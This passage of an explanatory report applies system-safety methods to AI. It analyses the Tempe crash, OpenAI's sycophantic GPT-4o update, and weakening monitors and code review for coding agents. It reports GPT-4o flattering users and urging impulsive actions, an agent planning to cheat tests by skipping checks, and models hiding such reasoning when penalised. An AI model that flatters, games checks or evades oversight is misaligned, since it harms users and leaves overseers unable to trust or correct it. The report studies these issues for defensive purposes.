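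They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system and that a better model does not necessarily make the system safer. One of their examples is software that chose which patients in the United States should receive extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill patients were. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have had the same problem.

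Kroll and colleagues find a precedent in *site reliability engineering*, the practice that large internet companies use to keep their services running. These services are complex, change constantly and fail in unforeseen ways, yet they are highly reliable. Engineers and managers agree beforehand on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up its budget, it can delay new features without having to argue for the delay each time.

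This precedent supports the argument about organisations better than the argument about AI. Downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money, while a chatbot's bad advice may go unnoticed and cost the company nothing. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, noting that site reliability engineering accepts "the right amount" of failure while safety engineering tries to avoid losses altogether, and that firms may need outside pressure where safety conflicts with their interests.

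They also leave open whether STAMP's tools need to change because developers often specify AI systems "inductively rather than procedurally", that is, by giving examples instead of writing out steps. This open question limits their own position. If a developer trains a payment model on 10,000 invoices, each labelled with the correct amount, the labels specify what the model should do with those invoices. No document specifies how it should read an invoice with an unfamiliar layout, and what it does with one depends on how the model generalised from the examples.

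Much of STPA still works when a component is learned. A constraint such as "The firm must pay only what it owes" applies to every invoice, whether or not the training data included one like it. Loss scenarios are harder to develop, because nobody wrote a control algorithm for the analyst to examine. Qi and colleagues looked for causes in the network's layers, Barrett and colleagues compiled a list of likely causes, and the PHASE researchers brainstormed around the diagram. Kroll and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that established methods can show where a system needs controls. However, those methods are much less able to predict what a learned component will do.

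### How strong the evidence is

Analysts have shown that they can complete an STPA of a learned system and get results that look sensible, but it is much harder to tell whether they found the hazards that matter. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical flight and Barrett and colleagues an imaginary agency, so neither team had incidents to compare with its results. For PHASE, the lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion. That check can identify an implausible hazard, but not one that the experts also missed.

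There is also little evidence comparing STPA with other methods. Barrett and colleagues say they did not compare their approach with alternatives. They cite Leveson's evidence that STPA has found hazards that other methods missed, but that evidence comes from systems without AI. In the 2022 interviews, practitioners discussed both FMEA and STPA, but none carried out a full analysis with either.

A better test would give several teams the same AI agent before its release. Some would use STPA, others FMEA or an unstructured discussion, all with the same amount of time. The organisers would seal the teams' lists and later compare them with the incidents that occurred. They would also need to count the false leads, because a list of 1,159 hazards is likely to match many incidents just by being long. A year without incidents would settle little because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the absence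 of accidents does not prove that a system was safe.

Organisers could measure how far analysts differ without waiting for an accident. In the PHASE paper, Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the results, and they recommend having several people with different backgrounds compare their lists. The overlap between two lists can even give a rough idea of how much both analysts missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one analyst finds n₁ loss scenarios, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

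N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 40 scenarios on one list, 30 on the other and 20 on both, N is 60. The two analysts have found 50 different scenarios between them, so about ten are probably still missing. The formula assumes that they worked independently and that every scenario was equally easy to find. Two analysts with the same training tend to find the same scenarios, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how strictly someone matches the two lists. If a strict rule matches only 10 of the 20 shared scenarios, N doubles to 120.

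## Investigating accidents that involve learned components with CAST

An accident can reveal a loss scenario that every analyst missed. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), Leveson's method for investigating accidents, uses the same accident model as STPA. Investigators use it to find out why the controls that should have prevented a loss did not. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists earlier CAST investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

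### The five parts of an investigation

Leveson set out CAST in a 2019 handbook. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of the handbook, divides an investigation into five parts.

1. *Assemble the facts.* Investigators define the system, the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. They list the events without drawing conclusions, and write down the questions that the events raise.
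2. *Model the control structure.* They draw the controllers, commands and feedback that existed to prevent this hazard.
3. *Examine each controller.* They explain how each one contributed and why its actions seemed right at the time. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record: the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context, and the flaws in its process model.
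4. *Find flaws in the structure as a whole.* Poor communication, cost pressure or gradual change may have affected several controllers at once.
5. *Recommend changes.* Investigators make someone responsible for each change and arrange to check later whether it worked.

Investigators who search for a root cause look for one fault to fix. This gives managers a definite task, but it lets investigators stop too early, as they could have done at Cali by blaming only the crew. In CAST, an operator's error is a symptom that needs explaining, and investigators treat phrases such as "should have" as signs of hindsight bias. This rule is useful because concluding that "the driver should have watched the road" ends the inquiry before anyone asks why nobody knew she wasn't watching.

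If someone has already done an STPA, investigators can reuse its control structure and check whether its loss scenarios include the accident. If they don't, the analysis was incomplete or the system has changed since. If they do, nobody put an effective control in place.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB organised its findings around a probable cause, so the CAST analysis here is an illustration based on the facts it gathered.

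The loss was the woman's death. The hazard was a car on course to hit a person and too close to stop. Four levels of control should have prevented it: the driving software, the safety driver behind the wheel, the Uber managers who ran the tests, and the state and federal authorities.

The woman was pushing her bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The software kept changing its label for her and its prediction of her path.

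| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
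| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new object as she steadily crossed the road. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict that she would cross only from her movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

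By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer steer around her. It then held back emergency braking for one second, without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the driver was supposed to take over. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert.

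A rough calculation shows what this design gave up. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop. It would still have hit her, but at a speed of about

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or 18 mph, less than half the actual 39 mph. This assumes that full braking began instantly. Another setting limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have removed much of the benefit. Uber later raised that limit to four times its earlier value and removed the delay.

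The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

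With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking restricted, the design depended on the safety driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

CAST investigators would ask more questions about her distraction. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls such long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. Uber originally put two people in each car but moved to one in autumn 2017, after a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events. The change let the company run more cars, but it also removed someone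 who might have noticed the phone.

Managers could have noticed it too, because a camera faced the driver. They rarely checked the recordings, although they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The managers' process model of her was wrong, and the recordings gave them the feedback to correct it.

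In the fourth part of CAST, investigators examine these decisions together. Engineers limited the car's emergency response because they expected the driver to be ready, but managers' decisions made that less likely. Either decision alone might have been tolerable. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager to consider them together, and its head of operations was responsible for safety. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan for approval before testing, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary.

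NTSB's report already lists most of this as contributing factors, so CAST would add less to a thorough investigation than its supporters might suggest. The main difference is that CAST does not rank the driver above the other factors. Someone who read only NTSB's probable cause might conclude that Uber needed better drivers, but the company changed much more. It put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking on and made the software retain an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

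### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decisions in enough detail to illustrate CAST again, although it is the company's account of its own mistake.

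OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it links such behaviour to mental health risks. It describes no particular injury, so an investigator would begin with a hazard, such as "ChatGPT reinforces a belief or impulse that could harm the user". ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The control structure includes the training process as well as the released chatbot. In the later stage of training, OpenAI combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

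Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The total is

primary score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on approval. The honest answer wins if w is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins if it is above. An engineer who raises w from 0.4 to 0.6 may see it as a minor adjustment, but it reverses which answer the training rewards.

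OpenAI then ran automated tests on the model, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their checks did not explicitly include sycophancy.

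The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the trial. Users' liking for flattery was a common cause that could make both the training signal and the trial unreliable.

The managers had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. They released the update, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision. The decision made sense at the time because they expected a fairly subtle change and, under their rules, a problem with the model's personality was not a reason to stop a release. Testers could report doubts, but the process did not specify how much weight to give them.

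The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another day. An investigation that stopped at one root cause might have settled for removing the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also promised to let behavioural problems block releases, add tests for sycophancy, give testers' judgements more weight and explain even small updates to users. These are changes to the control structure, and a CAST analysis would probably lead to similar ones.

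The handbook's summary also advises that the investigation team be independent of the managers who were in charge at the time. OpenAI does not name the people who approved the release or describe any commercial pressure on them, and an independent investigator would ask about both.

### Where CAST stalls

The third part of CAST depends on finding out why each controller acted as it did. People don't always give reliable answers. The Tempe driver told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction and her streaming records suggested she had been using the phone. Investigators could still test her answer against other evidence and use what is known about attention to explain her behaviour.

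The changing labels were much harder to explain. In one passage, NTSB says the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. That explains the failure to predict her path better than it explains the label, since the software was able to identify pedestrians. Elsewhere, NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither statement explains why the software labeled her a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Engineers could still fix the consequence, because retaining her earlier positions helps regardless of why the label changed.

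The GPT-4o case has no such simple repair. OpenAI offers only an early assessment that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to the company that trained the model. OpenAI names three of the changes: better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of the three would require training 2³ = 8 versions of the model, and testing every combination of ten changes would require 1,024. Removing one change at a time would require fewer versions, but could miss a change that contributed to the problem if the others can still produce it.

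Some AI agents write out their reasoning before acting, which may help answer CAST's question. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks on its code. The same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore check written reasoning against the agent's actions, as they would a witness's statement.

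Investigators can also run the model again, but the output may differ. If a prompt leads to a harmful action once in 200 runs, then by the 3/n rule an investigator needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Changing parts of the prompt may reveal what influenced the model, although Dobbe cites critics who argue that such findings need not correspond to anything people can change in practice.

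Any rerun also requires the version involved in the accident. The NTSB could identify the exact release of Uber's software in the car. ChatGPT users lost access to the flattering model when OpenAI withdrew it, so an outside investigator could rerun it only if the company had kept a copy and provided access.

In the public sector, even the first part of CAST can be difficult. A benefits agency's model may harm people through thousands of separate decisions, with no equivalent of the moment of impact in Tempe. Investigators would have to decide which decisions belong to the accident before they could ask what caused it. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) empirically studies system safety in government uses of machine learning. According to TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024),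 the research was motivated by concerns that include discrimination and large-scale mistakes that harm citizens. Kroll and colleagues cite the study to support recommending changes to the whole system.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence for incidents involving AI agents: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as design changes and approvals. The following list draws on these proposals and on the difficulty of rerunning a model.

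| Evidence | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs, written reasoning and tool calls | What information the model had when it acted |
| The exact version and settings, with a preserved copy of the weights | Whether the behaviour recurs, and how often |
| Changes to training data, reward signals and standing instructions | What may have produced the tendency |
| The tools, their permissions and any faults in them | What the agent could do, and whether a tool misled it |
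| Test results, objections and release decisions | Why people thought the system was ready |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. A log of every conversation with GPT-4o would not have shown that testers had doubts before the release.

Much of this evidence is private. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out an agent's written reasoning. Logs can also contain users' personal details, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that users may be identifiable even after a company removes their names. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a developer should include in an incident report from what it should keep and give investigators on request. This compromise is sensible if the developer keeps the material long enough.

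*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for multi-agent systems, which would support CAST investigations and help courts and insurers decide how much of the harm each party caused. These two uses may conflict, because people who fear blame tend to withhold information. US law addresses this for the NTSB by barring its reports from civil lawsuits for damages. Certified logs would be harder to alter, but would not make managers more willing to explain bad decisions.

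### What reporting rules ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compared the main reporting rules in mid-2026. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", while California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

| Law | Events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
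| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test for this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's clause on deception covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, but the EU definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened. The GPT-4o update would probably not have met either definition on the facts OpenAI published, even if both laws had applied at the time. Investigators in other industries learn from near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

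The reports would give a CAST investigator only a starting point. The European Commission's template covers dates, product and software versions, what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. Definitive root causes can wait for a final report. A framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also covers the setting, the system's autonomy, overreliance and human error. Asking for little at first is reasonable when a company has only days to reply. But a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also called for a "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", and Ezell and colleagues note that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis. In the GPT-4o case, the developer could have named the thumbs-up signal as the likely cause without mentioning the testers' doubts.

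## Resilience methods and the gradual weakening of safeguards

Incident reports begin with something that went wrong. Researchers in resilience engineering think that studying only these cases ignores most of the evidence, because the people involved in an accident had usually done the same work many times safely. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) gives the example of an activity that fails once in 10,000 attempts. An investigator who studies only the failure learns nothing from the 9,999 successes.

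In their white paper on health care, Hollnagel and colleagues call the usual approach Safety-I, in which analysts look for what failed and then fix it or add a barrier. In Safety-II, analysts study how work normally succeeds. Hollnagel and colleagues think it succeeds because people adjust. No procedure covers every patient, and staff and time run short, so doctors and nurses fit what they do to the conditions. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. Occasionally, several combine badly and cause an accident.

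### Work as imagined and work as done

Resilience engineers distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as managers and writers of procedures describe it, from *work as done*, the job as people carry it out. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that requiring people to follow them all the time would bring such a system to a standstill.

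In the invented kitchen-equipment firm, the bookkeeper is supposed to read the payment log every morning. Suppose that on busy days the bookkeeper only scans it for unfamiliar suppliers and very large sums. This shortcut works for months and leaves time to chase customers who owe money, but it would miss modest overpayments caused by a supplier's new invoice layout. The control structure looks the same either way, so an analyst would discover the shortcut only by watching the bookkeeper or asking.

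Hollnagel and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can manage safety by constraining normal work, because the variation that constraints remove is also what makes the work succeed. This contradicts STAMP, in which safety consists of enforcing constraints. Leveson replies that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Hollnagel and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong for the payment agent, since a rule that holds payments after £5,000 constrains the agent and still leaves the bookkeeper free to adapt. But their white paper also recommends keeping many existing methods and combining Safety-I with Safety-II, which is much easier to accept.

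### How FRAM works

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a procedure for finding dangerous combinations of ordinary variation. *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (Hollnagel, 2013) demonstrated it for Sweden's radiation safety authority on a reorganisation that put two reactors at the Ringhals nuclear plant under one organisation. The analyst begins with *functions*, which are activities such as planning or training, and describes each one by up to six *aspects*.

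| Aspect | What it covers | Planning at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A request for a plan |
| Output | The result | A plan |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | Enough information about the situation |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Staff, competence, computer support |
| Time | Limits on when it starts, when it ends or how long it takes | A deadline |
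| Control | What regulates it | Checklists for routine plans, probably nothing for unusual ones |

In FRAM, two functions are *coupled* when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. For example, training produces competence, which planning needs as a resource, so weak training can spoil plans long afterwards. Unlike the fixed links in a fault tree, the couplings between functions can change as conditions change.

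The analyst then estimates how much each function is likely to vary. Hollnagel rated 11 working conditions and judged four inadequate for the period just after the reorganisation: resources, training and experience, communication, and available time. Planning could therefore vary widely, and a plan might arrive late or contain mistakes.

*Resonance* occurs when variations in several functions reinforce each other until the result exceeds normal limits. Suppose a late plan reaches a maintenance crew that includes a new technician, on a day when the supervisor is covering two jobs. The plant regularly copes with each of these, but together they may produce a mistake that nobody catches. FRAM gives the analyst a plausible combination to look for and, ideally, a way to dampen it, but it doesn't estimate the probability.

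FRAM analysts normally need to know how people do the work. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* applies FRAM to drug infusions in a veterinary hospital and covers the compromises staff made between efficiency and thoroughness. It sorts variation into timing, such as a step done late, and precision, such as a step done inadequately.

### An AI developer that uses its own coding agents

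Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM and two control-based methods to an AI developer whose staff use a coding agent. The agent can change the company's own code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. The paper defines *loss of control* in organisational terms, as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm.

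The developer is generic, reconstructed from what companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published. The researchers asked what could still go wrong given the substantial safeguards it already has. Automated monitors examine the agent's sessions, people review its code before adding it to the company's codebase, and unusual commands usually need human approval.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for examining a system from a description of how people intend to run it. The analyst lists the controllers, commands and feedback in the description and looks for missing pieces. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. The sources were fairly detailed on monitoring and code review but much thinner on who is in charge. Four tasks had no named owner:

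- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The sources also describe mechanisms that restrict the agent's commands and access, but they do not identify who writes the rules. This matters because exceptions can accumulate, and reviewers, who examine one code change at a time, may never see how permissive the rules have become overall.

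Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they found nobody named in the sources with the power to cut back its use. This asymmetry is somewhat weakened by the paper's own list of control actions, which lets the same officer restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer when doubts arise about a model already in use. Companies may well have someone responsible for this, as for the four tasks above, but outsiders cannot check.

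For STPA, the researchers drew a control structure with a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. They highlight late shutdown, in which a delayed warning or decision lets the agent produce harmful output before the safety team stops it. OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes before review. That is quick for people, but an agent that kept working and ran a command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time. One of the paper's constraints is to slow the agent or hold back its output whenever it outpaces its overseers, much as the payment software holds payments until the bookkeeper approves the log.

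### Four ways to weaken a working safeguard

STPA is used to find flaws in the design of the controls. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, describing six functions, to ask whether well-designed controls could weaken through ordinary use.

| Function | Who performs it | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Vague instructions; approving the agent's actions without reading them |
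| Write and run code | Agent | Subtle defects that look like reasonable design choices |
| Add changes to the codebase | Automated checks and a human reviewer | Anything from careful examination to a cursory approval |
| Monitor the agent | Automated monitors and analysts | False alarms, missed problems, late warnings |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers, security staff | Assumed stable, except over weeks and months |

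Much of this variation combines at the third function, where a reviewer receives the developer's request and the agent's code and explanation, and applies the company's review rules. The monitor's risk score should help the reviewer, but the monitor runs after the session, so the score may arrive when the change is already in the codebase.

The paper calls its first pattern *correlated control drift*. Over several months, staff grant permission exceptions to finish urgent work, and analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the review rules stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. Suppose permissions, review and monitoring each independently let through one harmful change in ten, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard weakens until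 it lets through one in five, eight in 1,000 get past. The risk is then eight times higher, although each safeguard lets through only twice as many harmful changes as before.

Replacing the model can suddenly create a similar gap. Staff have tuned the monitors and review rules to the old model's behavior, and the new one may make different mistakes or work with more autonomy. Yang's model judges, for example, differed greatly from one version to the next. The danger is greatest if staff get the new model before anyone has finished testing it or updating the monitors.

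*Codebase saturation* is slower. The agent reads existing code before writing more, so its earlier work gradually becomes its guide. For example, an agent that tends to treat a missing measurement as zero might write tests that expect zero, and reviewers might accept them. If a developer corrects the mistake a year later, the tests that were meant to catch the agent's errors will fail, and the developer may conclude that the correction is wrong.

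In the last pattern, the agent's explanation weakens the review. The reviewer reads that a change "removes a redundant check" and looks at whether the code removes the check, when the important question is whether the check was redundant. The explanation may be an honest mistake rather than a deception. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can be misled this way. A company could easily test the claim by hiding the explanation from some reviewers until they have written down their own view of the code.

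### What FRAM has to assume

FRAM normally treats technology as stable and people as variable. Carlucci and colleagues had to change this assumption because a coding agent's output varies as much as a person's, but at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. Estimating the variation is harder than changing the assumption, because Hollnagel's list of working conditions includes fatigue, stress and team spirit, and no equally well-established list exists for agents. Carlucci and colleagues suggest some influences, such as vague instructions and random sampling, but these give an analyst little idea of when the agent will go wrong.

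FRAM also assumes that everyone and everything is doing its best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent that deliberately evades its monitors, and FRAM would be poorly suited to analyzing such an agent.

The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the evidence. FRAM is meant to model work as done, but they had only public documents, so they modelled work as imagined. They did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in a real company, and they declined to rank them by likelihood or severity. They used a language model to help suggest candidates. They discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. This makes the remaining four more credible as hypotheses, but only measurements inside companies can test them.

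### Measurements of code review

Some of those measurements now exist. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they join the codebase) per engineer. The company reached the target in about ten months.

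| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. On these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

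This resembles the first part of the drift pattern, in which the volume of work outgrows a fixed amount of attention. The company also deliberately changed its process by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes from the same author and month, and they drew about 9% more comments. Review thinned across the whole process, so comparing AI-written with human-written code would not have shown it.

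It is unclear whether safety suffered. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Automated reviewers may have been doing the job well, but one would expect the same results early in a drift, before the lost protection is needed. The study had no data on incidents or long-term maintainability, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

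Other data on code review are mixed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures for 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics to software teams. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review of agents' changes became more common. At the start of its observation period, projects merged more than half of these changes without review. By February 2026 they merged about 12% without review, close to the 14% for changes written by people. Drift is therefore not inevitable, since projects can tighten their controls as they gain experience.

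Speed is a poor measure of how careful a review was. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes generally merged faster than people's and received more comments, though the differences were negligible overall. What reviewers do matters more, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which human involvement often meant steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Someone who has spent an hour directing an agent probably shares its assumptions about the problem, a danger similar to the one in Carlucci and colleagues' last pattern.

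The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes direct evidence of over-reliance from a different task, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of extra effort suggests that a doubled review load would increase over-reliance. The experiment did not test whether a persuasive explanation also makes people less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

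### Whether people can adapt fast enough

Hollnagel defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep operating, and he considers the human contribution crucial. People make useful adjustments partly because they have learned how the work usually goes. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied needed about nine months of using AI tools to double their output, while Anthropic released three leading models within about five months: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

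Their output kept rising through these releases, so some of what they had learned seems to have carried over. However, knowing how to get working code from an agent is different from knowing which mistakes to expect. A reviewer who has learned that one model rarely breaks security checks can't assume the same of the next, which may break them more often even if it is better at almost everything else.

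Hollnagel recommends assessing the period just after an organisational change, when the risks are probably greater. A developer could likewise apply stricter review to a new model until staff have retested the monitors and seen what kinds of mistakes it makes. If that takes a month and a new model arrives every three months, the developer spends a third of its time in this unsettled period. Hollnagel mentions in a footnote that changes may come so often that work never becomes stable. Resilience would then depend on people's general skill at handling unfamiliar models, and nobody has measured how far that skill can replace experience with a particular model.

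Speed is harder to overcome, because even an experienced person can't intervene in something that finishes before the warning arrives. People can still adapt more slowly, by deciding which changes deserve attention. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested a way to do this on 33,707 changes by agents. Its model used simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which changes would take the most effort to review. Using these predictions, a project that could review only a fifth of the changes would catch 69% of the demanding ones. But a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous, such as a single-line change that removes a security check.

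*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, for incidents in which AI systems interact faster than people can oversee them. Engineers have to install these beforehand, which requires some foresight about the danger, and resilience engineers hoped to rely less on foresight. But they don't have to foresee everything, since a breaker could stop an agent that makes ten times its usual number of changes in an hour, whatever the reason. People would still have to decide when to restart the agent and whether the limit still makes sense after a new model arrives.

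A slow loss of protection is easiest to correct if someone is measuring it. The company in He and colleagues' study counted merged changes, which showed that output had risen but not that review had become less thorough. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to track the number of changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to an auditor.

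Even the basic records may become scarcer. Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests on the code-hosting service GitHub in June 2026, but some teams are abandoning the format. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which developers review changes inside their conversations with agents, and it turned off pull requests for Delta's own code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that projects that turn off pull requests disappear from new samples of them, so researchers lose the record they have used to study review.

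## The design basis in engineering and its absence in general-purpose models

A count of unreviewed code changes can show that a safeguard has weakened, but judging whether it is still strong enough requires a written statement of what it must withstand. Nuclear engineers call this statement the *design basis*. US regulations define it as the specific functions that a part of the plant must perform and the values that engineers chose as limits for its design.

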